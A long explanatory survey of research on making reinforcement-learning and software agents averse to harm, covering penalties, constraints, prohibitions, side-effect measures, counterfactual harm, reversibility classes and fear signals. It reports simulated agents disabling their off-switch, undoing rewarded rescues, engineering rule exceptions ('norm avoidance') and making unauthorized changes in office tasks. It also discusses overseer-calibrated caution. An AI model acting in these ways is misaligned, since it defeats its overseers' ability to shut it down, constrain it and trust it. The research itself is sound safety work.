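| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 | 173 |
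| 500 | 99.3 | 0.0066 | 15,100 |

A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent has more time to collect rewards before the harm, and because the penalty counts for less when the agent makes the mistake. Over 10 steps, the extra rewards account for most of the increase. Over hundreds of steps, the total discounted reward levels off near 100 points while the weight of the penalty keeps shrinking, so the penalty needed grows exponentially. A more patient agent needs a smaller penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty of about 105 is enough at 100 steps.

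The bound is proportional to the range of the rewards. If a designer sets the penalty at 10.6 and later adds a 100-point bonus for arriving early, the guarantee no longer holds. With rewards between 0 and 100, the penalty at 10 steps must be at least 1,057.

The derivation also assumes that the harmful course of action always causes harm. Passing a truck too fast, for example, usually hurts nobody. If it saves the agent 1 point and kills someone once in 10,000 passes, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is above 10,000 points.

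*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty for settings where chance matters. The penalty is the range of the rewards times the longest average time any policy takes to finish, divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. With a range of 1 and a time of 100 steps, the penalty is 100 if the agent fully controls the outcome, and 100,000 if its choices change the chance of a safe ending by only 1 in 1,000. The agent estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values it has seen. In settings with chance, the estimate grows as the agent enters unsafe states by mistake, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

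Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that in systems without chance, some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, and that any larger penalty does the same without making the policy worse at its task. They warn, however, that in practice a huge penalty can make an agent explore poorly and make the calculations unstable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues likewise found that larger penalties slow learning. When chance makes every useful action slightly risky, an enormous penalty can also push the agent into the inaction trap.

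No penalty helps an agent that has run out of safe options. Massiani and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the set of situations from which an agent can still avoid failure forever. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, five metres from a child who has just stepped into the road, has left this set before it hits anyone. The penalty has to influence the agent's behavior earlier, while braking can still prevent the collision.

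Many agents also keep some randomness in their choices, which helps them explore. Under a common rule called softmax, the odds of choosing the worse of two actions shrink exponentially as the gap in value between them grows. If that gap is 13.8 times the setting that controls the randomness, the agent picks the harmful action about once in a million choices. A larger penalty makes the harmful action rarer but never impossible. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), which studies agents rewarded for varied behavior, therefore defines a weaker standard of safety alongside the strict one, allowing each action that leads out of the viability kernel a small probability, δ.

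### Capping harm, forbidding acts and ranking safety first

The standard way to express a constraint on harm mathematically is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action in each situation has a reward and a separate, non-negative cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d, the cost budget. Both totals usually discount later steps.

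An example shows how this differs from other rules. Suppose that a driving agent can pass a parked truck in three ways, with these invented figures:

| Way of passing | Points for time saved | Chance of killing someone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Moderate | 6 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very slow | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The next table shows the best policy under four rules, and what happens when the points for saving time become 100 times larger.

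| Rule | Best policy | Expected deaths in a million trips | Best policy when time is worth 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100,000 per death | Moderate | 10 | Fast (1,000 deaths) |
| Average risk of at most 1 in 10,000 | Fast on 1 trip in 11, moderate on the rest | 100 | The same |
| Risk on each trip of at most 1 in 10,000 | Moderate | 10 | The same |
| Lowest risk first, points only to break ties | Very slow | 1 | The same |

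The cap on average risk holds no matter how much time is worth, but the agent uses all the risk it allows. It drives safely on most trips and fast on the rest, which account for 91 of the 100 deaths. Discounting can weaken a cap further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death 500 steps into a trip counts as only 0.0066 of a death, so a cap of 0.01 deaths per trip would permit such a death on every trip.

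In theory, a constraint with a budget of zero rules out harm, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if harm never happens. But learning algorithms satisfy constraints only approximately. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the budget to zero for two standard constrained algorithms in simulated navigation tasks, and the agents still often ran into hazards.

In *Self-Aware Active Learning*, the weight on fear rises when average fear is above its target and falls when average fear is below it. A long safe stretch therefore makes the agent less cautious. This is reasonable if the target is right, but risky if training has not yet included the rare cases that matter most.

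Forbidding individual actions prevents the agent from saving up its risk allowance for one dangerous trip. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a system will stay safe over the next H steps, using simulated runs labeled by whether the system failed within that time. It pairs this network with a shield that screens actions. Such a shield can stop only the dangers that the network recognizes. Small permitted risks also add up. An agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

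Ranking safety above the task is the strictest of the four rules, because no reward can compensate for any extra risk. But two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the task would hardly ever influence the choice. If the agent in the example could also stay parked, it would never drive. A common remedy is to treat risks within a small margin of the lowest as equal and choose among those actions by task reward. The designer then has to choose the margin, which is much like choosing a limit for each act.

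### A fixed weight, a learned aversion and a prohibition

So far, the designer has set the strength of the aversion. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) instead models an agent that learns it from feedback. The agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule that forbids it, such as a rule against sharing a confidential document. Many copies of the agent face the same choice at once. One of the two choices then earns the reward. The copies that made that choice multiply, and the others disappear.

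In this model, a population of copies grows fastest when the share of copies that take an action equals the share of the time that people reward it. If people reward completing the task 80% of the time, 80% of the copies should complete it, because a population whose copies all act alike dies out the first time they are all wrong. If people never reward breaking the rule, no copy should break it.

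An agent with fixed weights compares the stakes of the task with the stakes of the rule and uses a softmax to choose. If the weight on the task is positive, the agent will probably break the rule once the task's stakes are high enough. Brennan and colleagues calculated the weights that best fit a simulated environment in which people never approved of breaking a serious rule. With those weights and rule stakes of 2.5, the agent breaks the rule 0.5% of the time when the task's stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3, and 99.6% when they are 6. A weight of zero on the task prevents this increase, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it to.

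An agent that learns from experience keeps a count for each kind of situation. Its probability of breaking the rule is

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where n is the number of times it has met the situation and k is the number of those times that the feedback favored breaking the rule. The prior consists of α and β, which work like imaginary past experiences for and against breaking it.

An even prior sets both to 1, so the agent starts with a probability of 1/2. If the feedback always favors the rule, k stays at 0. The probability then falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 8), or 1 in 10, after 8 exposures, to 1 in 100 after 98, and to 1 in 1,000 after 998, but it never reaches zero.

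The stakes of the task don't appear in this formula, so a bigger reward cannot induce the agent to break the rule in a situation it knows. But while learning the rule, a single copy of the agent breaks it about 4.2 times on average in the first 98 exposures, and has only a 1 in 99 chance of never breaking it. That many violations may be tolerable when the harm is rudeness or happens in a simulator, but not when real people die. The agent also learns any errors in the feedback. If evaluators mistakenly approve of a harmful act 1% of the time, the agent's probability of taking that act settles at 1%.

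Later training can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose that after those 98 exposures, the agent moves to a training environment that rewards only completed tasks. Each new exposure adds 1 to both k and n, so the probability of breaking the rule climbs from 1 in 100 back to 1/2 after 98 more exposures. But the agent is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once by the 12th. More experience with the rule delays the first violation, though less than proportionally. After 1,000 exposures that favor the rule, it takes another 1,000 to bring the probability back to 1/2, yet a violation is more likely than not by the 37th.

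An agent that forgets is even easier to retrain. If its probability of breaking the rule moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, as a cached value does, 7 exposures are enough to raise that probability to 1/2, however long the agent had followed the rule.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks that learned to predict which choice people would reward. Once the networks had seen each situation about 139 times, the researchers trained them in an environment that rewarded only the task. After 21 more exposures per situation, networks that kept training on their whole history broke serious rules with a probability of 0.12. For networks that trained only on the newest data, the probability passed 0.97 after 3.5 more exposures per situation. Other networks, which learned by reinforcement to repeat whatever had earned them a reward, never broke a serious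 rule at familiar stakes. But when the stakes of the task were double the highest they had met, they broke it with a probability of 0.69 or 0.83, depending on whether they had trained on their history. All these networks are tiny, with only two or three inputs, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is in larger models.

A designer can make the learned aversion stronger by raising β, the number of imaginary experiences against breaking the rule. An infinite β is a prohibition, because no amount of real experience can weaken the aversion. The table gives figures from Brennan and colleagues for α = 1. The last column shows what happens if the designer is wrong and people want the forbidden act 5% of the time.

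| Strength of prior (β) | Average violations in 139 exposures, if the rule is right | Exposures needed to undo the aversion, after 100 that favored the rule | Chance that 100 copies survive 139 exposures, if the rule is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 100 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 199 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.1% |
| Infinite (a prohibition) | 0 | Never | 0.1% |

A strong prior therefore protects people when the designer is right but does badly when the designer is wrong. For example, an agent that may never delete a user's files cannot help a user who has a good reason to erase them. The last column exaggerates this drawback, because in the model every copy that refuses a wanted task disappears. If only some of those copies disappear, always obeying the rule can be the best policy even if people occasionally want it broken. An agent can then obey the rule without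 exception while the evidence supports it, and stop doing so if enough evidence builds up against it. The model also leaves out the option of asking someone first, which would often be sensible before deleting a file.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should prohibit an act if they can be sure that people never want it, and otherwise let the agent learn from a prior as strong as their confidence. Deliberately running someone over meets the standard for prohibition, while deleting data usually doesn't. A prohibition also has to refer to something the agent can choose to do or not do. A designer can't prohibit accidents, because every trip carries some risk, but can prohibit passing within a metre of a pedestrian above a certain speed.

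### Getting around the rule

Most practical rules have exceptions, and an agent can learn to bring the exceptions about. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance". In one version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. In another example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is running late, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

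A stronger aversion doesn't solve this problem. The tram never breaks its rule, so even an infinite penalty for breaking it would change nothing. Similarly, a coding agent that is allowed to delete only temporary files could label a file as temporary and then delete it.

Alcaraz addresses the problem by estimating whether the agent is responsible for the exception. The agent learns how likely each action is to make the rule stop applying, and it is responsible if it picks an action that makes this more likely than some other available action would. During an exception, doing what the rule normally forbids counts against the agent only if it is responsible. For example, a car may drive on the pavement if the road is completely blocked, unless the car blocked it.

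The thesis combines this test with strict rankings. The simplest ranking puts avoiding violations first, then avoiding forbidden acts under exceptions that the agent caused, and then the reward. Under a second, the agent also prefers a route that fully complies with the rule whenever one leads to the goal, so the car takes a detour instead of driving on the pavement. A third lets the agent use exceptions that arise while it pursues another legitimate goal. For example, a household that used less energy so that it could share some with its neighbors may then use the resulting exception to buy more from the national grid.

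Alcaraz compared the rankings on six small test cases. The policy that maximized reward behaved correctly in one case, and the three rankings did so in four, five and six. The cases involve no chance, and each contains only a handful of situations. They also reflect Alcaraz's own view of correct behavior, and Alcaraz accepts that some people would prefer the second ranking's answer in the energy-sharing case. The designer must specify every rule and its exceptions in advance, and the second and third rankings also need a list of the agent's legitimate goals.

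## How harm and irreversibility are defined for an agent

Designers can't penalize or forbid every harmful act individually, because in a setting like a kitchen or a company's computer system, no list of such acts would be complete. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of harm and irreversibility that an agent can calculate itself.

### Why a ban on irreversible actions fails

The simplest general rule, that an agent must never do anything it cannot undo, would rule out most useful work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. An agent following this rule would never make one, however much somebody wanted it.

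A fixed penalty for irreversible changes is more flexible, because a valuable enough task can outweigh it. But the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so if the task requires one irreversible step, further damage adds nothing to the penalty.

People also make irreversible changes, including harmless ones such as eating lunch. An agent that gets more reward for keeping the starting state reachable has a reason to prevent these changes.

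Suppose a robot has to carry a book across a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and a person at a table is about to eat a meal. The robot can walk around the vase or knock it over, and it can leave the meal alone or take it away. If the robot does nothing, the vase stays whole and the person eats. The room can end up in four states, since the vase is whole or broken and the meal is eaten or uneaten. All four are possible at the start, but nobody can mend a broken vase or bring back an eaten meal.

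### Counting lost options

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight β and subtracts the result from the task reward. The table compares this measure with a fixed penalty for putting the starting state out of reach.

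| What the robot does | Fixed penalty | Options lost since the start | Options lost compared with doing nothing | Options lost or gained compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks round the vase, leaves the meal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks round the vase, takes the meal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Breaks the vase, leaves the meal | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Breaks the vase, takes the meal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

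Under the fixed penalty, a robot that leaves the meal alone receives a penalty of 1 whether or not it breaks the vase. Relative reachability adds a penalty for breaking the vase, but if the baseline is the starting state, the robot still minimizes its penalty by taking the person's food. Doing nothing is a better baseline because the person would have eaten anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for letting them eat. But it isn't penalized for taking the meal either, so it would do so for even a tiny reward. Only the measure in the last column, which counts gains as well as losses, discourages this.

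Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few squares. In one, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Agents that used relative reachability with the starting state as baseline took the dish off the belt, while agents that used an inaction baseline left it alone. In another, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the short route pushes a box into a corner. The longer route pushes it in a safer direction, but that push is also irreversible in a strict sense, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. The agent with the fixed penalty therefore had no reason to prefer the safer push and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

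These experiments are early work, and the exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical outside such tiny worlds. The measure also gives every state the same weight, so a death counts for no more than a broken vase if both make equally many states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from human feedback, but this brings back part of the problem of specifying what matters.

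### What "doing nothing" means

Penalizing an agent for departures from an inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted had it done nothing, can give it an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and a robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after the rescue the room differs from the baseline. If the penalty also covers reversible changes, the robot keeps being penalized for this difference and can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and their agents learned to do it. A medical robot with the same penalty would have a reason to let a patient die after receiving the reward for saving them.

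One remedy is a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. This penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. To catch delayed damage, the calculation also simulates what would happen next if the agent stayed idle.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a different case in which the stepwise baseline fails. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. A baseline in which the robot never left the house does give it a reason to close the door. The paper therefore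 recommends returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the task, although its experiments did not include the vase on the conveyor belt.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where an agent that stopped steering would crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no damage, so the agent receives no penalty for it, and it could also receive none for hitting a cyclist. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but a designer has to know that the task is driving to choose it.

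### Keeping other goals possible

A designer may discover only later that the reward was wrong. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, argue that the agent should meanwhile preserve its ability to pursue other goals, since one of them may turn out to be the right one. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalizes changes in how well it could do on them:

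reward = task reward − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing))

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s. Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase, to serve the meal to someone else and to deliver a letter. If it waits while the person eats, the Q-values for these goals are 0.9, 0 and 0.9, a total of 1.8. Breaking the vase lowers the first from 0.9 to 0, and taking the meal raises the second from 0 to 0.9. Each action changes the total by 0.9, which is half of 1.8, so the penalty for each is 0.5λ.

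Counting gains has a price, since mending a broken vase would also incur a penalty. Turner and colleagues accept this because of the off-switch. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue more goals than one that lets people shut it down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. They compared several versions in five gridworlds:

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch working | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
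|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

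The auxiliary rewards were random. The agents normally had 30 of them, but five were enough to produce cautious behavior. However, the version that passed every test planned ahead with a perfect model of its world, and a version without such a model disabled its off-switch.

The formula also shows when the agent falls into the inaction trap. Reaching the goal ends the task, after which the agent can get no reward on any auxiliary goal. The fraction in the formula is then 1, so finishing a task worth 1 point gives the agent 1 − λ points. At the usual λ of 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing, but if λ is above 1, it never finishes.

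The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could carry out a later task. A task that would take N steps has a value of γ^N, where γ is the discount factor, and the bonus is proportional to the average value over all possible tasks. With a discount factor of 0.9, if a robot has taken a person's meal and could serve it to someone else in three steps, that task has a value of about 0.73. If the person has eaten the meal, the value is 0, so the robot would gain by taking it.

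To remove this incentive, the method imagines a second robot that has done nothing so far, and pays for a future task only when both robots could have finished it:

value of a future task = γ^max(N, N′)

N′ is the number of steps the idle robot would need to complete a task. The idle robot can never serve the eaten meal, so N′ is infinite for that task and the real robot gains nothing by taking the meal. But if the idle robot would need eight steps to put flowers in the vase and the real robot would need five, that task is worth 0.9^8, or about 0.43, and the real robot loses that value if it breaks the vase.

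Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from the baseline for any purpose other than the current task. They prove that in deterministic environments, no course of action earns a larger bonus than the baseline, so the bonus never rewards interference. In these environments, their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They leave stochastic environments and the choice of baseline to later work.

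The future-task bonus helped most in puzzles where the agent had to collect coins by moving boxes out of the way. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so a reward for reversibility did not protect the boxes. In a puzzle with two boxes, agents with the reversibility reward got both boxes stuck, while agents with the exact future-task bonus got none stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and agents using a neural network to approximate the bonus still caused 1.04 side effects per attempt.

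### Harm compared with what would have happened

Attainable utility and future tasks concern what the agent can still do, which is an indirect way to measure harm to a person. Counterfactual harm, the measure that Richens and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead compares how well off someone is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action:

harm = average over y* of max(0, U(default, y*) − U(a, y))

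Here a is the action taken and y is the actual outcome. The outcome y* is what would have happened to the same person under the default, and U measures how good an action and its outcome are for that person. If the default is to leave the meal alone, taking it harms the person who was about to eat it. If that person eats the meal, nobody is harmed, although eating it is just as irreversible. Breaking the vase does harm only if somebody cares about the vase.

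In the example of the mild and harsh drugs, half of patients would die untreated. If the harsh drug's effect on a patient is unrelated to whether that patient would have survived untreated, it harms 10 patients in 100, an expected harm of 0.1 deaths per patient. It cures 80% of patients, so its expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 lives per patient. The mild drug cures 60% and harms nobody, so its expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both drugs, which matches the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues proved that this subtraction always gives the improvement over the default.

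A clinical trial alone cannot establish these figures, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The 20 in 100 patients who died on the harsh drug might all have died of the disease anyway, which would make the drug's harm 0, or they might all have lived without the drug, which would make its harm 0.2. To tell these possibilities apart, the agent needs a causal model of how the drug and the disease work.

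This gap between outcomes and harm also helps explain why, as Richens and colleagues proved, objectives that score only what happened can become harmful when conditions change. Suppose drugs A and B each save 80 patients in 100. At first, A fails only patients who would have died anyway, while B kills only patients who would have lived. Then the disease changes and the drugs swap roles, but each drug's survival record stays the same. An objective that scores only the treatment and the outcome therefore ranks the drugs in the same order both times, so in one of the two periods its top-ranked drug does needless harm.

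Human feedback doesn't solve this problem. Doctors could teach the agent to count a death under B as worse than a death under A, but that would be right before the change and wrong after it. Retraining on new records can't help either, since they look the same as the old ones. An agent that always takes the default action avoids the problem, because its harm is zero by definition, but it never treats anyone.

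Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent maximizing utility minus λ × harm, where λ is the strength of its aversion to harm, never chooses needless harm in this sense, whatever the conditions. That result assumes the agent knows the correct causal model. In the example with drugs A and B, the agent would have to get the new model from something other than the survival records, such as knowledge of how the disease changed.

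The measure can matter in practice even without a shift. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with no drug as the default. The dose that most reduced symptoms on average was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Near the top of the range, a slightly larger dose helps the average patient very little but makes some patients considerably worse off. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and give up only 2% of the average benefit.

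Whether an agent has done harm depends heavily on the default. A doctor who withholds a standard cure does no harm if the default is no treatment, but does harm if the default is standard care. The choice of default therefore partly determines what counts as causing harm and what counts as merely allowing it.

### Harm as a limit on a controller

Earlier methods for keeping a vehicle within safety limits often raise the penalty until the vehicle stops breaking them. If it sometimes starts in a position where a collision is unavoidable, the penalty keeps rising and training becomes unstable. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, used counterfactual harm to solve this problem. Their agent pays only for the damage it adds to what a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible, would have caused:

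harm = max(0, agent's violation − max(0, default's violation))

A violation here could be the distance by which a vehicle crosses a boundary. If the vehicle would have crossed it by 1 metre under braking, and the agent crosses it by 3 metres, the harm is 2. If the agent crosses it by half a metre, the harm is 0.

The comparison has to use the same random conditions for both policies. Suppose the road is dry half the time and icy half the time, and braking crosses the boundary by 0 metres on dry road and by 2 metres on ice. An agent that crosses it by 1 metre in both conditions is no worse on average, but on dry road it causes a violation that braking would have prevented. Its counterfactual harm is therefore 1 metre on dry road and 0 on ice.

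Vaskov and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rover in a U-shaped corridor and a simulated truck parking its trailer. They started each vehicle from 20,000 random positions, including many from which braking alone could not prevent a violation. With a limit on the probability of harm, the rover caused harm in 2% of runs, compared with 3% to 10% for eight formulations that did not use counterfactual harm. A limit on the amount of harm worked better for the truck, which caused harm in 11% of runs, compared with 14% to 23% for the same eight formulations. Simulating what the default would have done added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the truck.

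The simulator could replay the same friction and noise under both policies, which nobody can do on a real road. The measure also sets a low standard when the default policy is weak. If the default is to brake in a straight line, an agent that does so and hits a pedestrian it could have steered around has done no harm by this measure. The experiments involved a single vehicle and no pedestrians.

### Counting other people's options

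A robot that preserves only its own options can leave other people with fewer. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term for how well others will be able to do once the agent has finished:

final reward = α₁ × agent's reward + α₂ × expected value of the final state to others

In one gridworld, an agent cooks with peanuts in a shared kitchen. The next cook is allergic to them and can't use the kitchen unless it is disinfected. An agent that plans as if it were the next cook spends one step wiping the kitchen clean, while one that accounts for the other cook's needs spends two steps disinfecting it. In another test, a tall agent that accounts only for its own future tasks may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to reach it.

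This term also rewards the agent for helping, for example by preheating the oven. The designer can penalize harm without rewarding help by capping the value to others at its level when the agent started. In these experiments the others act only after the agent has finished, so the tests can't show whether it would interfere with someone who is already eating.

Giving more weight to other people doesn't always make an agent behave better. In one test, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. The agent tramples the garden when it gives the owner a weight of 0, and walks around it when the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person to take a longer route. The agent also needs reasonable estimates of what other people value, on comparable scales. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues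 warn that wrong estimates could make the agent harmful, and that it may put off finishing a task to avoid the penalty that comes at the end.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

All these penalties need a weight, and the designer usually has to find it by trial and error. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each action the agent is considering and also a cautious baseline action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

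usefulness − λ × Σ |score of the action − score of the baseline|

This extends attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, for which nobody can calculate the Q-values. After each action, the weight changes according to the result:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and η at 0.1, a bad action raises λ by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen good actions cancel one bad one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad actions near 1 in 20.

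Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss exceeds the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of actions, even if the situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible. The proof assumes that the baseline is harmless and that a high enough λ always makes the agent choose it. In a text adventure with moral choices, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. With the 15% target, the agent scored about as well as it did without a penalty. The method also stayed close to its targets when weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger coding agent.

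This approach suits frequent, minor harms better than irreversible ones, because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

### Sorting software actions

For software agents, checks on individual actions can start from how far each action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* works out what each of its four classes of action costs if the user changes their mind:

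| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent, or harmless | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | Another action restores the previous state exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact reversal, but a remedy makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Always more than zero |
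| Irreversible, or final | No remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of data | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

The name of the first class is slightly misleading. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a file also fits that definition. The actions in this class are harmless because they leave the world unchanged.

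The costs in the last two rows do not depend on the agent's planning ability, since no planner can unsend an email. They fall only if someone changes the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel a booking, or if the agent leaves irreversible steps until last. In simulated office tasks where the user changed the request midway, an agent that used the classes to decide what to undo discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for an agent that undid everything and started again. The two agents produced work of similar quality.

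Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances, such as whether a deleted file has a backup. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore treats reversibility as a promise about recovery that whoever deploys the agent has to keep. It sorts actions into five classes and by default requires approval for the three that are hardest to undo. If someone has declared a backup that doesn't exist, the agent may delete the only copy without asking. Tool labels can also be wrong. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard treats these labels as advisory.

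Other schemes adapt the classes to particular kinds of work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, blocking a card as partially reversible, and sending funds as irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) turns the classes into scores. An action that can be exactly reversed keeps its full weight, one that can be remedied loses a share of that weight, and one that has an effect outside the system scores 0. For example, if an action has a weight of 1 and its remedy leaves 30% of the damage, it scores 0.7. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, warns against offering an "undo" button that gives a false impression of what it can restore.

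Being able to undo an action doesn't make it safe. Switching off a ventilator and switching it back on restores the machine exactly, but the patient may have died in between. *Can You Undo It?* likewise points out that people may remember a public message after the agent deletes it, and that a compensable action can do serious harm before any remedy arrives.

The classes also leave out whether the user wanted the change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user did not authorize as a side effect. In 201 simulated office tasks, 11 leading models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. They did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a test that checked only whether the agent achieved the goal would have missed those changes. Ambiguous instructions made such changes more common, but the rate was still 8.4% in tasks where the instructions were clear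 and the difficulty lay in how the records and tools were connected.

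## Driving agents trained in simulation with a fear signal

An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to crash before it learns to avoid crashing. To warn agents earlier, several research groups have trained them with an extra signal that rises as a crash gets closer. They call the signal fear, but it is only a number that predicts danger, and the training works the same way whether or not the agent feels anything. If the goal is an aversion to harming others, it matters whether the number predicts danger to them or only to the agent.

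### Remembering past crashes

The fear signal began as a remedy for forgetting. An agent that stores its Q-values in a neural network learns mainly from recent experience. Once it learns to avoid crashes, they nearly disappear from its training data. The network then loses what it learned about them, and the agent starts crashing again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians now and then to keep avoiding them the rest of the time.

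They demonstrated the problem with a game in which a player earns more points the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes past the top. A standard agent quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it began to move uphill from every position and fell off.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network that learns to recognise danger. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program labels the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of steps that count as dangerous is the fear radius. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every dangerous example, so this network doesn't forget. It outputs a number F between 0 and 1, and the agent moves each Q-value towards

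reward + best Q-value in the next situation − λ × F(next situation)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. Half of the network's training examples are dangerous, a far higher share than a competent agent meets, so F works better as an alarm than as an estimate of probability.

In the hill game, every agent with this alarm stopped falling within 14 runs. In a second game, where agents balanced a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short fear radius kept failing. Their alarm sounded only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole up, so the researchers widened the radius to 20. Showing a standard agent its old catastrophes more often, without the alarm, did not help.

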